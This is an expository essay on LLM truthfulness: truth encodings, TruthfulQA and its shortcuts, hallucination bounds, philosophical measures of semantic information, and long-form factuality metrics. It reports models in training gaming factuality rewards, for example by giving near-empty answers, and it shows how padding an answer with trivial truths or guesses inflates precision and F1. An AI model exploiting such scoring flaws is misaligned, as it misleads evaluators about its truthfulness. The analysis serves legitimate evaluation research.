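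*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Recognising that a claim is false therefore helps a model predict what follows. For example, after reading that the moon landing was a hoax, a model predicts better if it raises the probability that the text will go on to call the Earth flat.

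They tested the idea with short artificial sequences, each containing two subjects and an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading lowers its loss on the second attribute by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

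This is one bit when true and false sequences are equally common, and 0.88 bits when 30% are true. A model could also save 0.88 bits in the Canberra example by telling the sources apart.

A small model trained on sequences that were 99% true learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 training batches, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them even when the first statement in a sequence was false. A signal separating true from false sequences appeared only after around 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability when the first statement was false.

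Ravfogel and colleagues traced how the signal works. The model combines the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave smaller numbers than if they conflict. A later step rescales the numbers to a standard size, which strengthens what remains after a true statement and makes the next prediction more confident. The signal did not emerge when every training sequence was true and the model had to learn all its parameters. That model apparently needed some false sequences in training to learn the distinction.

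The evidence from natural text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels concern whether an event happened, and a truthful article can report that several events did not happen, so the clustering does not establish that false assertions occur together.

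Their experiment with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, bears more directly on the hypothesis. The model completed factual sentences about the languages people speak. The right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the right answer usually became more probable, even after false sentences.

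In this work's artificial data, the "true" attribute is defined as the one that most often accompanies a subject. By that standard, a model trained on the Australian corpus would represent "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true. The signal may follow the truth closely where most texts are right, as they are about many everyday facts. An objective that rewarded this signal would still need an independent check for cases in which most texts are wrong.

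### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed *TruthfulQA* to find such cases. They wrote 817 questions about subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried their first questions on GPT-3, a large model of the time, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them.

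The best model in the original study gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

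We would expect this result from the Canberra calculation if the larger models had learned the distribution of web text more accurately. But the larger models might have done worse because of how the questions were phrased. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on those versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results make phrasing an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out every other weakness.

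The scoring also bears on the dispute over whether information must be true. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer could reduce the uncertainty raised by the question. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human participant's. Another 42% of the model's answers were false and informative.

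Floridi would consider "false and informative" a contradiction, and so would Lundgren, who makes informativeness depend on truth. The benchmark counts an answer as informative whether or not it is true, and scores truth separately. Its category of answers that are both true and informative comes close to what Floridi means by information.

In *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin and colleagues report that the later reversal of this trend seems to hold even for models that have only been pre-trained. Models with further training still do considerably better than pre-trained models of similar ability. Lin and colleagues credit training methods that target truthfulness, but note that greater knowledge also raises scores.

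The improvement before later training is consistent with the account of likelihood training above. A larger model may be better at recognising that carefully worded questions are usually followed by well-researched answers. It may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers, which have been public for years.

Developers now often use a multiple-choice version, which has its own problems. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a simple decision procedure that could in theory choose the right answer 79.6% of the time without access to the question. For example, several of the false options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. Lin and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, which suggests that they had not been relying much on the extra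 options.

The revised TruthfulQA still allows shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak and colleagues show that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues report that a model Chandak's team trained on the options alone reached 83% on this version of TruthfulQA. Namjoo's team used a much cruder method, based on just six features of an answer, such as its length, hedging and number of negative words. It correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false.

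Negative words were the most useful clue, because the right response to a question about a myth often begins with "No". Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to such patterns, which left 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the accuracy of their crude method to 52.2%. They also wrote new questions whose false answers had the style typical of true ones. A classifier built on one small language model scored only 26.7% on these questions after training on the full benchmark, and 45.0% after training on the reduced set. The classifier had evidently learned the style of a correction better than the difference between truth and falsehood.

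According to Namjoo and colleagues, TruthfulQA is still the default test of whether models repeat human falsehoods. A high score on the multiple-choice version is now weaker evidence that a model avoids those falsehoods than it appears to be.

### Errors from error-free text

A model can also produce falsehoods absent from its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the rate of such errors has a lower limit when the training text contains no errors. Their theorem connects writing a correct statement with the easier task of recognising one.

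Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real writing, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem states that

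error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model makes an error when generating text. The misclassification rate is how often it gets a test item wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

If the model classifies some errors as valid, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them at least as often as their share of all errors. The model may also classify some valid texts as errors. If δ is small, it gives texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real writing. Valid texts below the threshold can take up only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, which has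 a factor of two because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the items and δ is close to zero, it must produce errors at least 19% of the time.

Minimizing cross-entropy keeps δ small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows this by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. If δ is not zero, some such adjustment would lower the loss, so a sufficiently flexible model will make it during training. A small δ is a weak form of calibration to text. In the Australian corpus, the model that gives Sydney 70% is perfectly calibrated in this sense, although it is badly wrong about Australia.

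*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier theorem about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. The newer work extends it to questions and to replies such as "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pre-training. This is because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many others the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear many times in the training data. Error-free text would fix the problem with Canberra but not the one with obscure birthdays.

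Other errors occur because the model is too simple for its task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

The theorem allows for AI systems that never produce falsehoods. A program with a fixed database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error, but it would predict text poorly and its δ would be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore limits its claim that errors are inevitable to models that have only been pre-trained. Later training can reduce errors by moving a model away from the distribution of text, and the paper also proposes changes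 to how tests grade guessing.

Even if every sentence in the corpus were true and informative, likelihood training would still reward the model for spreading probability over plausible statements it cannot check, some of which would be false. Accepting the veridicality thesis and training only on what it counts as information would therefore not solve the problem.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

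In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. A politician who tells every town that its people make it wonderful may never have considered whether that is true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that this description fits ChatGPT better than "lying" or "hallucinating" does. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They take indifference to mean having no attitude towards the truth, so a language model could produce soft bullshit even if it had no mental states.

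The philosopher Sarah Fisher thinks they are broadly right but that their definition does not quite work. She objects that indifference may itself be a state of mind and, more seriously, that something without intentions may not be saying anything at all. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shh", but nobody would say the wind was speaking carelessly. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention attitudes, under which a machine bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a proposition it has not assessed for truth or falsity.

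On this definition, a model that only predicts the next word is bullshitting, even when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Developers can remove this fault, for example by having a system compare its draft answers with reliable sources, or pass a question about the distance between two cities to a program that calculates it from their coordinates. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, and it invented a detailed story. A month later it replied that there was no record of such an event. Fisher takes the change as a sign that some form of checking is possible, though the replies alone don't show what caused the change.

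Critics who call likelihood training indifferent to truth are right about cross-entropy, which for a given model and text would be the same whichever city was Australia's capital. It is less clear that they are right about the trained models. Ravfogel and colleagues found a signal in Llama 3 8B that separates true statements from false ones and affects what the model predicts next. It is debatable whether this counts as assessing a statement, since the signal may only reflect what most texts contain, and the model can use it to continue a false text more convincingly.

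Under Fisher's definition, a model that never checks its answers would still be bullshitting even if its developers had trained it so thoroughly that all its answers were true. Yet it would get full marks on any truthfulness test that scored only its answers.

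## Measuring how much true content a statement has

If a test marks answers only as true or false, "There is someone in the library" earns the same credit as an exact head count, and a count that is off by one earns the same credit as a count that is off by forty. Several philosophers have proposed finer measures of how much a statement gets right about the world.

A small example adapted from *On Quantifying Semantic Information* (D'Alfonso, 2011) makes the measures easy to compare. Suppose the weather in a town is hot, rainy and windy, and nothing else about it matters. Each of these three facts could have been otherwise, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. Someone asks two language models about the weather. Answer A is "It is hot," which is true but leaves out the rain and wind. Answer B is "It is hot and rainy, and there is no wind," which covers all three facts but gets the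 wind wrong.

### Inaccuracy, vacuity and informativeness

Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) starts from the distance between a statement and the situation it describes. In his example, nine people are in a library. It would be false to say that there are ten people or that there are fifty, but ten is much closer. It would be true to say that somebody is there or that there are nine or ten people, but the first statement would also be true if there were two hundred. A statement can therefore be far from the situation because it contains errors, which Floridi calls inaccuracy, or because it leaves too much open, which he calls vacuity.

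He puts both on one scale from −1 to +1. A complete and exact description of the situation scores 0. Other true statements score above 0, up to +1 for tautologies, which fit every possible situation. False statements score below 0, down to −1 for contradictions, which fit none.

For a false statement, the distance from 0 is

inaccuracy = false component claims / all component claims

B makes three claims and one of them is false, so its inaccuracy is 1/3 and it sits at −1/3. For a true statement, the distance is

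vacuity = situations left open / all possible situations

A is consistent with four of the eight situations, those in which it is hot, so its vacuity is 4/8, or 1/2. Even the complete truth would have a vacuity of 1/8 by this formula, because it is consistent with the actual situation. Floridi therefore needs a separate rule to set its vacuity to 0.

The last step turns distance into a score:

informativeness = 1 − distance²

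A scores 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75 and B scores 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89, so the false answer, B, counts as more informative than the true one, A. Squaring removes the minus sign, so an error and an omission at the same distance lower the score by the same amount.

Squaring also means that the first errors lower the score less than later ones. In a statement with six claims, the first error lowers the score from 1 to 0.97, while the sixth lowers it from 0.31 to 0. Floridi says he wants the opposite pattern, in which the first fault does the most damage, as it does when somebody betrays a trust. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, cannot see what purpose this requirement serves and drops it. The requirement matters if the formula is used as a reward, because a model would lose less than 3% of its score for one false claim among six.

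The pattern Floridi describes does appear in a second measure, which he derives from the area under the curve of the first. He calls it the quantity of semantic information. For a true statement with vacuity v, it works out as

quantity = 1 − (3v − v³)/2

The quantity of information falls steeply at first and then levels off as a true statement becomes less specific. A has an informativeness of 0.75, but its quantity of information is only 0.31 of the maximum possible for a statement about the town's weather. Floridi left the corresponding measure for false statements to later work, so the formula gives no comparable figure for B.

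### From likelihood to likeness

Floridi sums up his approach as a move "from likelihood" to "likeness". Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured a statement's content by its likelihood, meaning how probable it was before any evidence. "It is hot, rainy and windy" and "It is cold, dry and still" each describe one of the eight situations, so each has a probability of 1/8 and, on their measure, a content of 7/8. Floridi instead measures how closely each description matches the actual weather. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.

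Floridi keeps the older formula but reinterprets it as a measure of the data in a message, which anyone can calculate before comparing the message with the world. Calculating a score for how closely a message matches the world also requires knowing the actual situation. A developer can calculate cross-entropy from a text and a model's probabilities, but must know that it is hot to calculate the informativeness of A. Floridi's theory assumes that the situation is fully known.

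### Near misses and vague truths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of likeness with a caterer. Exactly 200 people will attend an event. One person tells the caterer to expect 201, which is false, and another says to expect between 100 and 200, which is true. The false figure is more informative. If the caterer relies on it, there will be one meal too many, but relying on the true statement could leave the caterer 100 meals short. Floridi likewise concludes that a falsehood very close to the facts may be preferable in practice to a truth very far from them.

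But his formula for inaccuracy does not produce this result by itself. "There will be 201 people" makes one claim, which is false, so its inaccuracy is 1/1 and its informativeness is 0. "There will be 2,000 people" gets the same score, and both score lower than the vague truth.

A designer needs a scale suited to numbers to rank such statements sensibly, and Floridi allows different scales for different applications. One possibility is to treat a head count as 100 claims, that there is at least one person, at least two, and so on up to 100. If nine people are in the library, the answer "ten" gets one claim wrong and scores 0.9999, while "fifty" gets 41 wrong and scores 0.83. "There is someone in the library" fits 100 of the 101 possible head counts from 0 to 100, so it scores only 0.02. "Ten" now scores far higher than this vague but true statement, but only because of how the designer divided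 the statement into claims.

Some false statements cannot be divided in any obvious way into true and false claims. One example is "It is cold or dry," which is false in the hot and rainy town. D'Alfonso points out that Floridi gives no clear way to count its errors. In Floridi's example, six yes-or-no facts yield 64 possible situations and 2⁶⁴ propositions. His classes cover 14 types of proposition.

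D'Alfonso also objects that Floridi measures false statements by counting their parts but true statements by counting situations. The two methods can give the same score to statements that seem to deserve different scores. For example, "It is hot", which is true, and "It is hot but dry", which is half wrong, both score 0.75. D'Alfonso finds a similar pair in a world with four facts and judges that the true statement carries more information.

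### Informative but not information

Floridi holds that false content is not information, yet his formula gives a positive score to every false list of claims with at least one true item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles the two by separating informativeness from information. On this view, the figure of 201 guests is informative, but it is not information because it is false. B is likewise highly informative but not information. But on Lundgren's account in *Does semantic information need to be truthful?*, B is information but not informative.

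Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, argues that the separation comes from outside the theory's mathematics. The formula does not distinguish the scores of false statements in kind. It gives B a score of 0.89, which then does not count as information under the veridicality thesis.

Floridi's usual defence is that the true part of a false message is what informs people. This works well for B, because its true part, "It is hot and rainy", can be stated separately. Medeiros replies with the example of the ideal gas, a model that is false of every real gas but predicts the behaviour of many gases well. The model is not a mix of true and false claims, so it has no true part to extract. Physicists would say that it carries approximate information, which Floridi's theory does not allow for.

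Medeiros is right that the formula does not contain the thesis. But it is coherent to add a rule to the formula, and a designer who wants every false answer to score 0 can do it in one line. The difficulty for Floridi is that the score ranks answers by how close they come to the truth, while the rule discards that ranking for all the false ones.

### Contradictions and Coghill's alternative

Floridi built his theory partly to stop contradictions from getting the highest score. Coghill shows that the formula for inaccuracy does not achieve this. "It is hot and it is not hot" makes two claims, one of which must be true, so its inaccuracy is 1/2 and its informativeness is 0.75, the same as A's. If a model describes the weather fully and correctly and then adds "there is no wind", it contradicts itself, but its informativeness is still 0.94 because only one of its four claims is false. No contradiction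 of this kind can reach an inaccuracy of 1.

The formula also fails in the other direction. "It is cold" describes weather the town could have had, so by Floridi's conditions it should score above −1. But its only claim is false, so the formula gives it −1, the score reserved for contradictions.

Coghill concludes that Floridi has not removed the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. This is a little harsh, because Floridi separately assigns contradictions a value of −1, which gives them a score of 0. But this rule helps only if the grader notices the contradiction. A program that just counted true and false claims in a long answer would reward a model for asserting something on one page and denying it on the next.

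D'Alfonso doubts that every contradiction deserves a 0. If someone adds the denial of the last entry to a database of 100 correct entries, the database contradicts itself, but nearly everything it contained is still there. D'Alfonso extends a measure of closeness to the truth by letting a claim be "both true and false", which counts as half right. "It is hot and not hot" then scores 0.5, and the complete description of the weather with "it is not hot" added scores 0.67. This suits long answers better than a flat 0 because a model would not lose credit for everything else it got right over a single contradiction.

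Coghill's own proposal replaces the single scale with two axes at right angles, one for true statements and one for false ones. Statements that mix true and false claims lie between them. For a true statement, the distance from the actual situation is

distance = (situations left open − 1) / (possible situations − 1)

A false statement has the same distance as its denial, and informativeness is again 1 minus the square of the distance. The complete truth now scores 1, and tautologies and contradictions score 0, without any special rules.

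The drawback is that a statement and its denial always score the same. A gets 0.82, and so does "It is cold". The denial of the complete truth, "It is not hot, rainy and windy all at once", gets the full score of 1. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two doors, one hiding a fortune and the other death, and two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If you know which guard is the liar, you learn just as much by asking him as by asking the honest one, because you can reverse his answer.

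The defence works only for someone who already knows that an answer is false and can therefore recover a truth by denying it. Someone who asks a language model about the weather usually doesn't know this. B scores only 0.27 on the same formula, because its denial, "It is not hot, rainy and still", rules out just one situation. The measure would thus reward a model three times as much for saying that it is cold as for getting two facts out of three right. It may have merits as a measure of what an ideal reasoner could work out, but it would make a poor reward for truthfulness.

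### Three ways to read the veridicality thesis

Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, distinguishes three readings of the claim that information must contain truth, each with its own measure. A statement might be informative only if it is true, only if it is close to the whole truth (truthlike), or only if it is partly true.

If informative statements have to be true, the natural measure is

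truth-only content = 1 − vacuity for a true statement, and 0 for a false one

A scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. B scores 0 because of its mistake about the wind.

The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the idea of truthlikeness to explain how science can progress from one false theory to a better one. In 1963 he proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than a rival if it implies all the truths the rival does and no further falsehoods, and also implies either more truths or fewer falsehoods. Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that by this definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory. Part of the reason is that adding any new truth to a false theory also adds a new falsehood. For example, if someone wrongly says that there is no wind and then correctly adds that it is raining, they now also imply the false statement "It is raining and there is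 no wind".

Later theories avoid the problem in various ways. The one Cevolani uses compares situations directly. The distance between two situations is the share of facts on which they differ, so "hot, rainy and still" is 1/3 away from the actual weather. A statement usually leaves several situations open, and the measure combines the nearest with the farthest:

truthlikeness = 1 − (γ × nearest distance + (1 − γ) × farthest distance)

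The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. A leaves open the actual weather, at a distance of 0, and "hot, dry and still", at a distance of 2/3. With equal weights (γ = 1/2), A scores 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. B leaves open a single situation at a distance of 1/3, so it also scores 0.67.

The measure of partial truth uses only the farthest situation:

partial truth = 1 − farthest distance

A scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, and B scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For a list of simple claims, the score is the share of all the facts that the list states correctly.

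The table gives the results for a range of answers, calculated from the formulas. A few of Cevolani's printed values are slightly wrong. For example, he gives the complete truth a truth-only content of 1, but it leaves one of the eight situations open, so the correct value is 7/8.

| Answer | Floridi's informativeness | Truth-only content | Truthlikeness (equal weights) | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
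| Three facts right | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Two right, silent on the third | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| A: one right, silent on two | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B: two right, one wrong | 0.89 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One right, two wrong | 0.56 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A tautology | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One wrong, silent on two | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Three wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truth-only content prefers A, partial truth prefers B, and truthlikeness with equal weights cannot separate them. Floridi's own measure sides with partial truth.

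Cevolani uses such comparisons to work out which reading fits Floridi's theory. The reading that requires truth does not fit, because Floridi's measure gives B a positive score. Truthlikeness does not fit either, because it gives a tautology 0.5, whereas Floridi and almost everyone else think tautologies convey nothing. It also distinguishes between one mistake and three, which Floridi's measure does not do when a statement contains nothing true. Partial truth agrees with Floridi on both points, and Cevolani recommends it as a replacement for Floridi's formula. In *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About the Truth*, Cevolani (2014) again finds partial truth the most adequate. He does not claim this proves the veridicality thesis, and suspects it would be better to analyse truth and information separately and build the other notions from them.

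D'Alfonso's interpretation of a closely related measure, due to Tichý and Graham Oddie, makes the tautology's score of 0.5 look less strange. Their measure takes the average distance from the truth of all the situations a statement leaves open, and for these answers it gives the same truthlikeness values as the table. D'Alfonso imagines a person who has to pick one of those situations at random. Someone who hears only that it is hot will be right about the temperature and, on average, about one of the other two facts, so two out of three. Someone who believes B is also right about two out of three. Someone who hears a tautology has to guess all three facts and, on average, gets half of them right.

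This explains why A and B tie. But the tie doesn't reflect that someone who hears A knows they are guessing about the wind and can look out of the window, while someone who believes B has no reason to check.

The averaging measure can give a stronger true statement a lower score than a weaker one. "It is hot or windy" scores 0.61, but the stronger true statement "It is hot and dry, or it is windy" scores 0.60, because it rules out a situation that is better than average. In the three-fact world, D'Alfonso counted 2,187 ways to pair a true statement with a true statement that follows from it, and in 366 of them the stronger statement scored lower. A model trained on this measure would sometimes score higher by replacing a precise true statement with a vaguer one.

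Even so, measures of truthlikeness capture something that a verdict of true or false misses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Martin Frické observed that a false statement can carry more information than its true denial. B is an example, because its denial, "It is not hot, rainy and still", is true but leaves open seven of the eight situations. The denial scores 0.5 for truthlikeness, against 0.67 for B, and zero for partial truth.

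### The price of a false claim

The measures differ most in how much a mistake lowers the score. Suppose a model correctly says that it is hot and rainy, then wrongly adds that there is no wind. Truth-only content falls from 0.75 to 0, truthlikeness from 0.83 to 0.67, and Floridi's informativeness from 0.94 to 0.89. Partial truth stays at 0.67.

That last result is a serious drawback for training. A statement never has a lower degree of partial truth than any statement it implies, so a model's score never falls when it says more. The model could state something about every fact, even those it had no information about, and be rewarded for whatever turned out to be right. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) lists conditions that philosophers have proposed for a good measure of closeness to the truth, including that adding content to a false statement should sometimes move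 it further from the truth. Partial truth fails this condition, and a reward based on it would encourage models to pad their answers with guesses.

The same work describes a score, from earlier research by Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, that makes the price of a mistake explicit:

score = (true claims − φ × false claims) / number of facts

φ is the number of correct claims needed to make up for one false claim. A scores 0.33 whatever φ is, because it contains no mistakes. B scores (2 − φ)/3. When φ is 0, mistakes carry no penalty, and the score is the same as partial truth. When φ is 1, A and B tie at 0.33, as they do on truthlikeness with equal weights. When φ is 2, B scores 0, the same as silence, and when φ is above 2, B scores lower than silence.

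Changing γ in the formula for truthlikeness has a similar effect. When γ is above 1/2, the nearest situation gets more weight. A is then more truthlike than B, because A is consistent with the actual weather and B is not.

D'Alfonso considers a harsher rule, which gives a true statement its Bar-Hillel–Carnap content and a false one minus its content. A would score 0.5 and B −0.88. But an answer that got all three facts wrong would also score −0.88, because it rules out as many situations as B. D'Alfonso therefore rejects the rule for false statements. In training, it would not reward a nearly correct answer over a completely wrong one, which matters when the model cannot yet produce a correct one.

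A designer can also weight some facts more than others, as D'Alfonso suggests. For a sailor, the wind might count for 0.6, the rain for 0.3 and the heat for 0.1. A then scores 0.55 on the averaging measure, and B scores 0.4. For a tourist deciding whether to pack an umbrella, the rain might count for 0.6 and the wind for 0.1. A would then score 0.65, and B would score 0.9.

The veridicality thesis does not determine which of these measures to use. A designer who applies it to whole answers will give B no credit, because B is false. If the designer applies it to each claim separately, B contains two pieces of information and A only one. The thesis does not determine how much to deduct for the false claim about the wind in either case. That depends on who relies on the answer, and for the sailor the mistake could do far more harm than knowing that it is hot would do good.

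## Scoring the claims in a long answer

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If information must be true and a grader applies that rule to a whole biography, one wrong date reduces the score to zero. Tests of long answers therefore usually apply the rule to each claim separately.

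### Precision, recall and F1 at K

FActScore established the usual procedure. A person or a language model splits an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A checker compares each of them with a source, in this case Wikipedia, and the score is

precision = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%, excluding cases where a system declined to answer. The metric gives every claim equal weight, and Min and colleagues acknowledged that it does not account for omissions.

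In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method with an automatic grader called SAFE. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, since nobody can check "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "his" refers to. It then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google searches. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements.

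Wei's team also wanted to penalise answers that say too little. This is difficult because, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer would contain. They therefore chose a number K, the number of supported claims that a reader would want, and defined

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

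F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Until an answer reaches K supported claims, the second formula simplifies to

F1 at K = 2 × supported claims / (all claims + K)

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' metric, keeps this formula but extracts only claims that a search could verify. It leaves out advice, opinions and fiction, whereas SAFE had extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also uses the neighbouring sentences as context when extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the grader.

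### The weather answers again

In the town where it is hot, rainy and windy, answer A says only that it is hot, and answer B gets the heat and rain right but the wind wrong. The table gives the claim-counting scores for A, B, a complete answer, and a padded version of B that adds seven trivial truths, such as "The town has weather."

| Answer | Precision | F1 at 3 | F1 at 10 | True minus false claims |
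|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one right, silent on two | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1 |
| B: two right, one wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1 |
| All three right | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 3 |
| B plus seven trivial truths | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8 |

Precision is 1 minus Floridi's inaccuracy, or 0.67 for B. His informativeness score for B is higher, at 0.89, because he squares the inaccuracy before subtracting it. Precision also has no counterpart to his vacuity, so every true answer scores 1 however little it says. Used alone, it encourages short answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models in training often learned to avoid errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a trained model that produced an average of 0.6 claims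 per biography. It had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 37.4%, but a recall of 1.9%.

At least for simple lists of claims without repetition, recall with K set to the number of facts is the same as partial truth, the measure Cevolani recommends. F1 combines recall with precision, and K determines which matters more. B scores higher than A when K is 3, but when K is 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8, because a reader who wants only one fact gains nothing from B's second fact.

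F1 at K also rewards some guessing. While an answer has fewer than K true claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current score. A model that has said only "It is hot" scores 0.5 when K is 3, so it gains on average from any guess about the rain that is more than 25% likely to be right.

For lists of simple claims about n facts, subtracting false claims from true ones always produces the same ranking as truthlikeness with equal weights, since

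truthlikeness = 1/2 + (true claims − false claims) / 2n

The equivalence holds only if each claim concerns a different one of the n facts. The seven trivial truths are not among the three weather facts, so they would not affect truthlikeness. But a program that only counts true claims gives the padded answer 8 points and the complete answer 3.

### Replacing K with a list of facts

Much of the criticism concerns the choice of K. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models under test, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

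Benchmarks from 2026 replace the estimate with a list of facts. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed set of facts taken from an expected response, and K is the number of facts in that set. However, its formula still counts the model's supported claims rather than the listed facts they cover. If the grader does not remove duplicates, an answer that states one listed fact K times gets full recall.

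In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) avoid this by counting how many reference facts an answer covers. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them, and merge near-duplicates. Repeating a fact in the answer therefore doesn't raise the count. They tested six models on biographies and on two sets of broader questions, LongFact and LongForm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on biographies, with a precision of 14.1% and a recall of 10.9%. GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 on LongFact, 36.8%. On LongForm it had the highest precision, 33.4%, but a recall of only 7.2%.

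Jafari and colleagues conclude that models omit facts more than they get them wrong. Their figures support this for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

These scores are not comparable with those from other graders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has a precision of 8.0% on biographies in this work and 35.1% in the October 2026 tests by Amatya and colleagues, who used VeriScore with web searches. The two groups asked about different sets of people, but the source used for checking probably explains more of the gap. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of search results, precision fell by about twenty points. On a set of general factual instructions, the same model's precision was 61.8% and its F1 at 19 was 61.5%. All these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late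 2026, so the figures are more useful for understanding the graders than for judging what AI can now do.

### Padding with trivial truths

One of B's three claims is wrong. Adding seven trivial truths raises its precision from 0.67 to 0.9 without adding any information about the weather or correcting the mistake about the wind. F1 doesn't solve this problem because the trivial truths also count towards recall. When K is 10, the padded answer scores almost twice as high as the complete and correct one.

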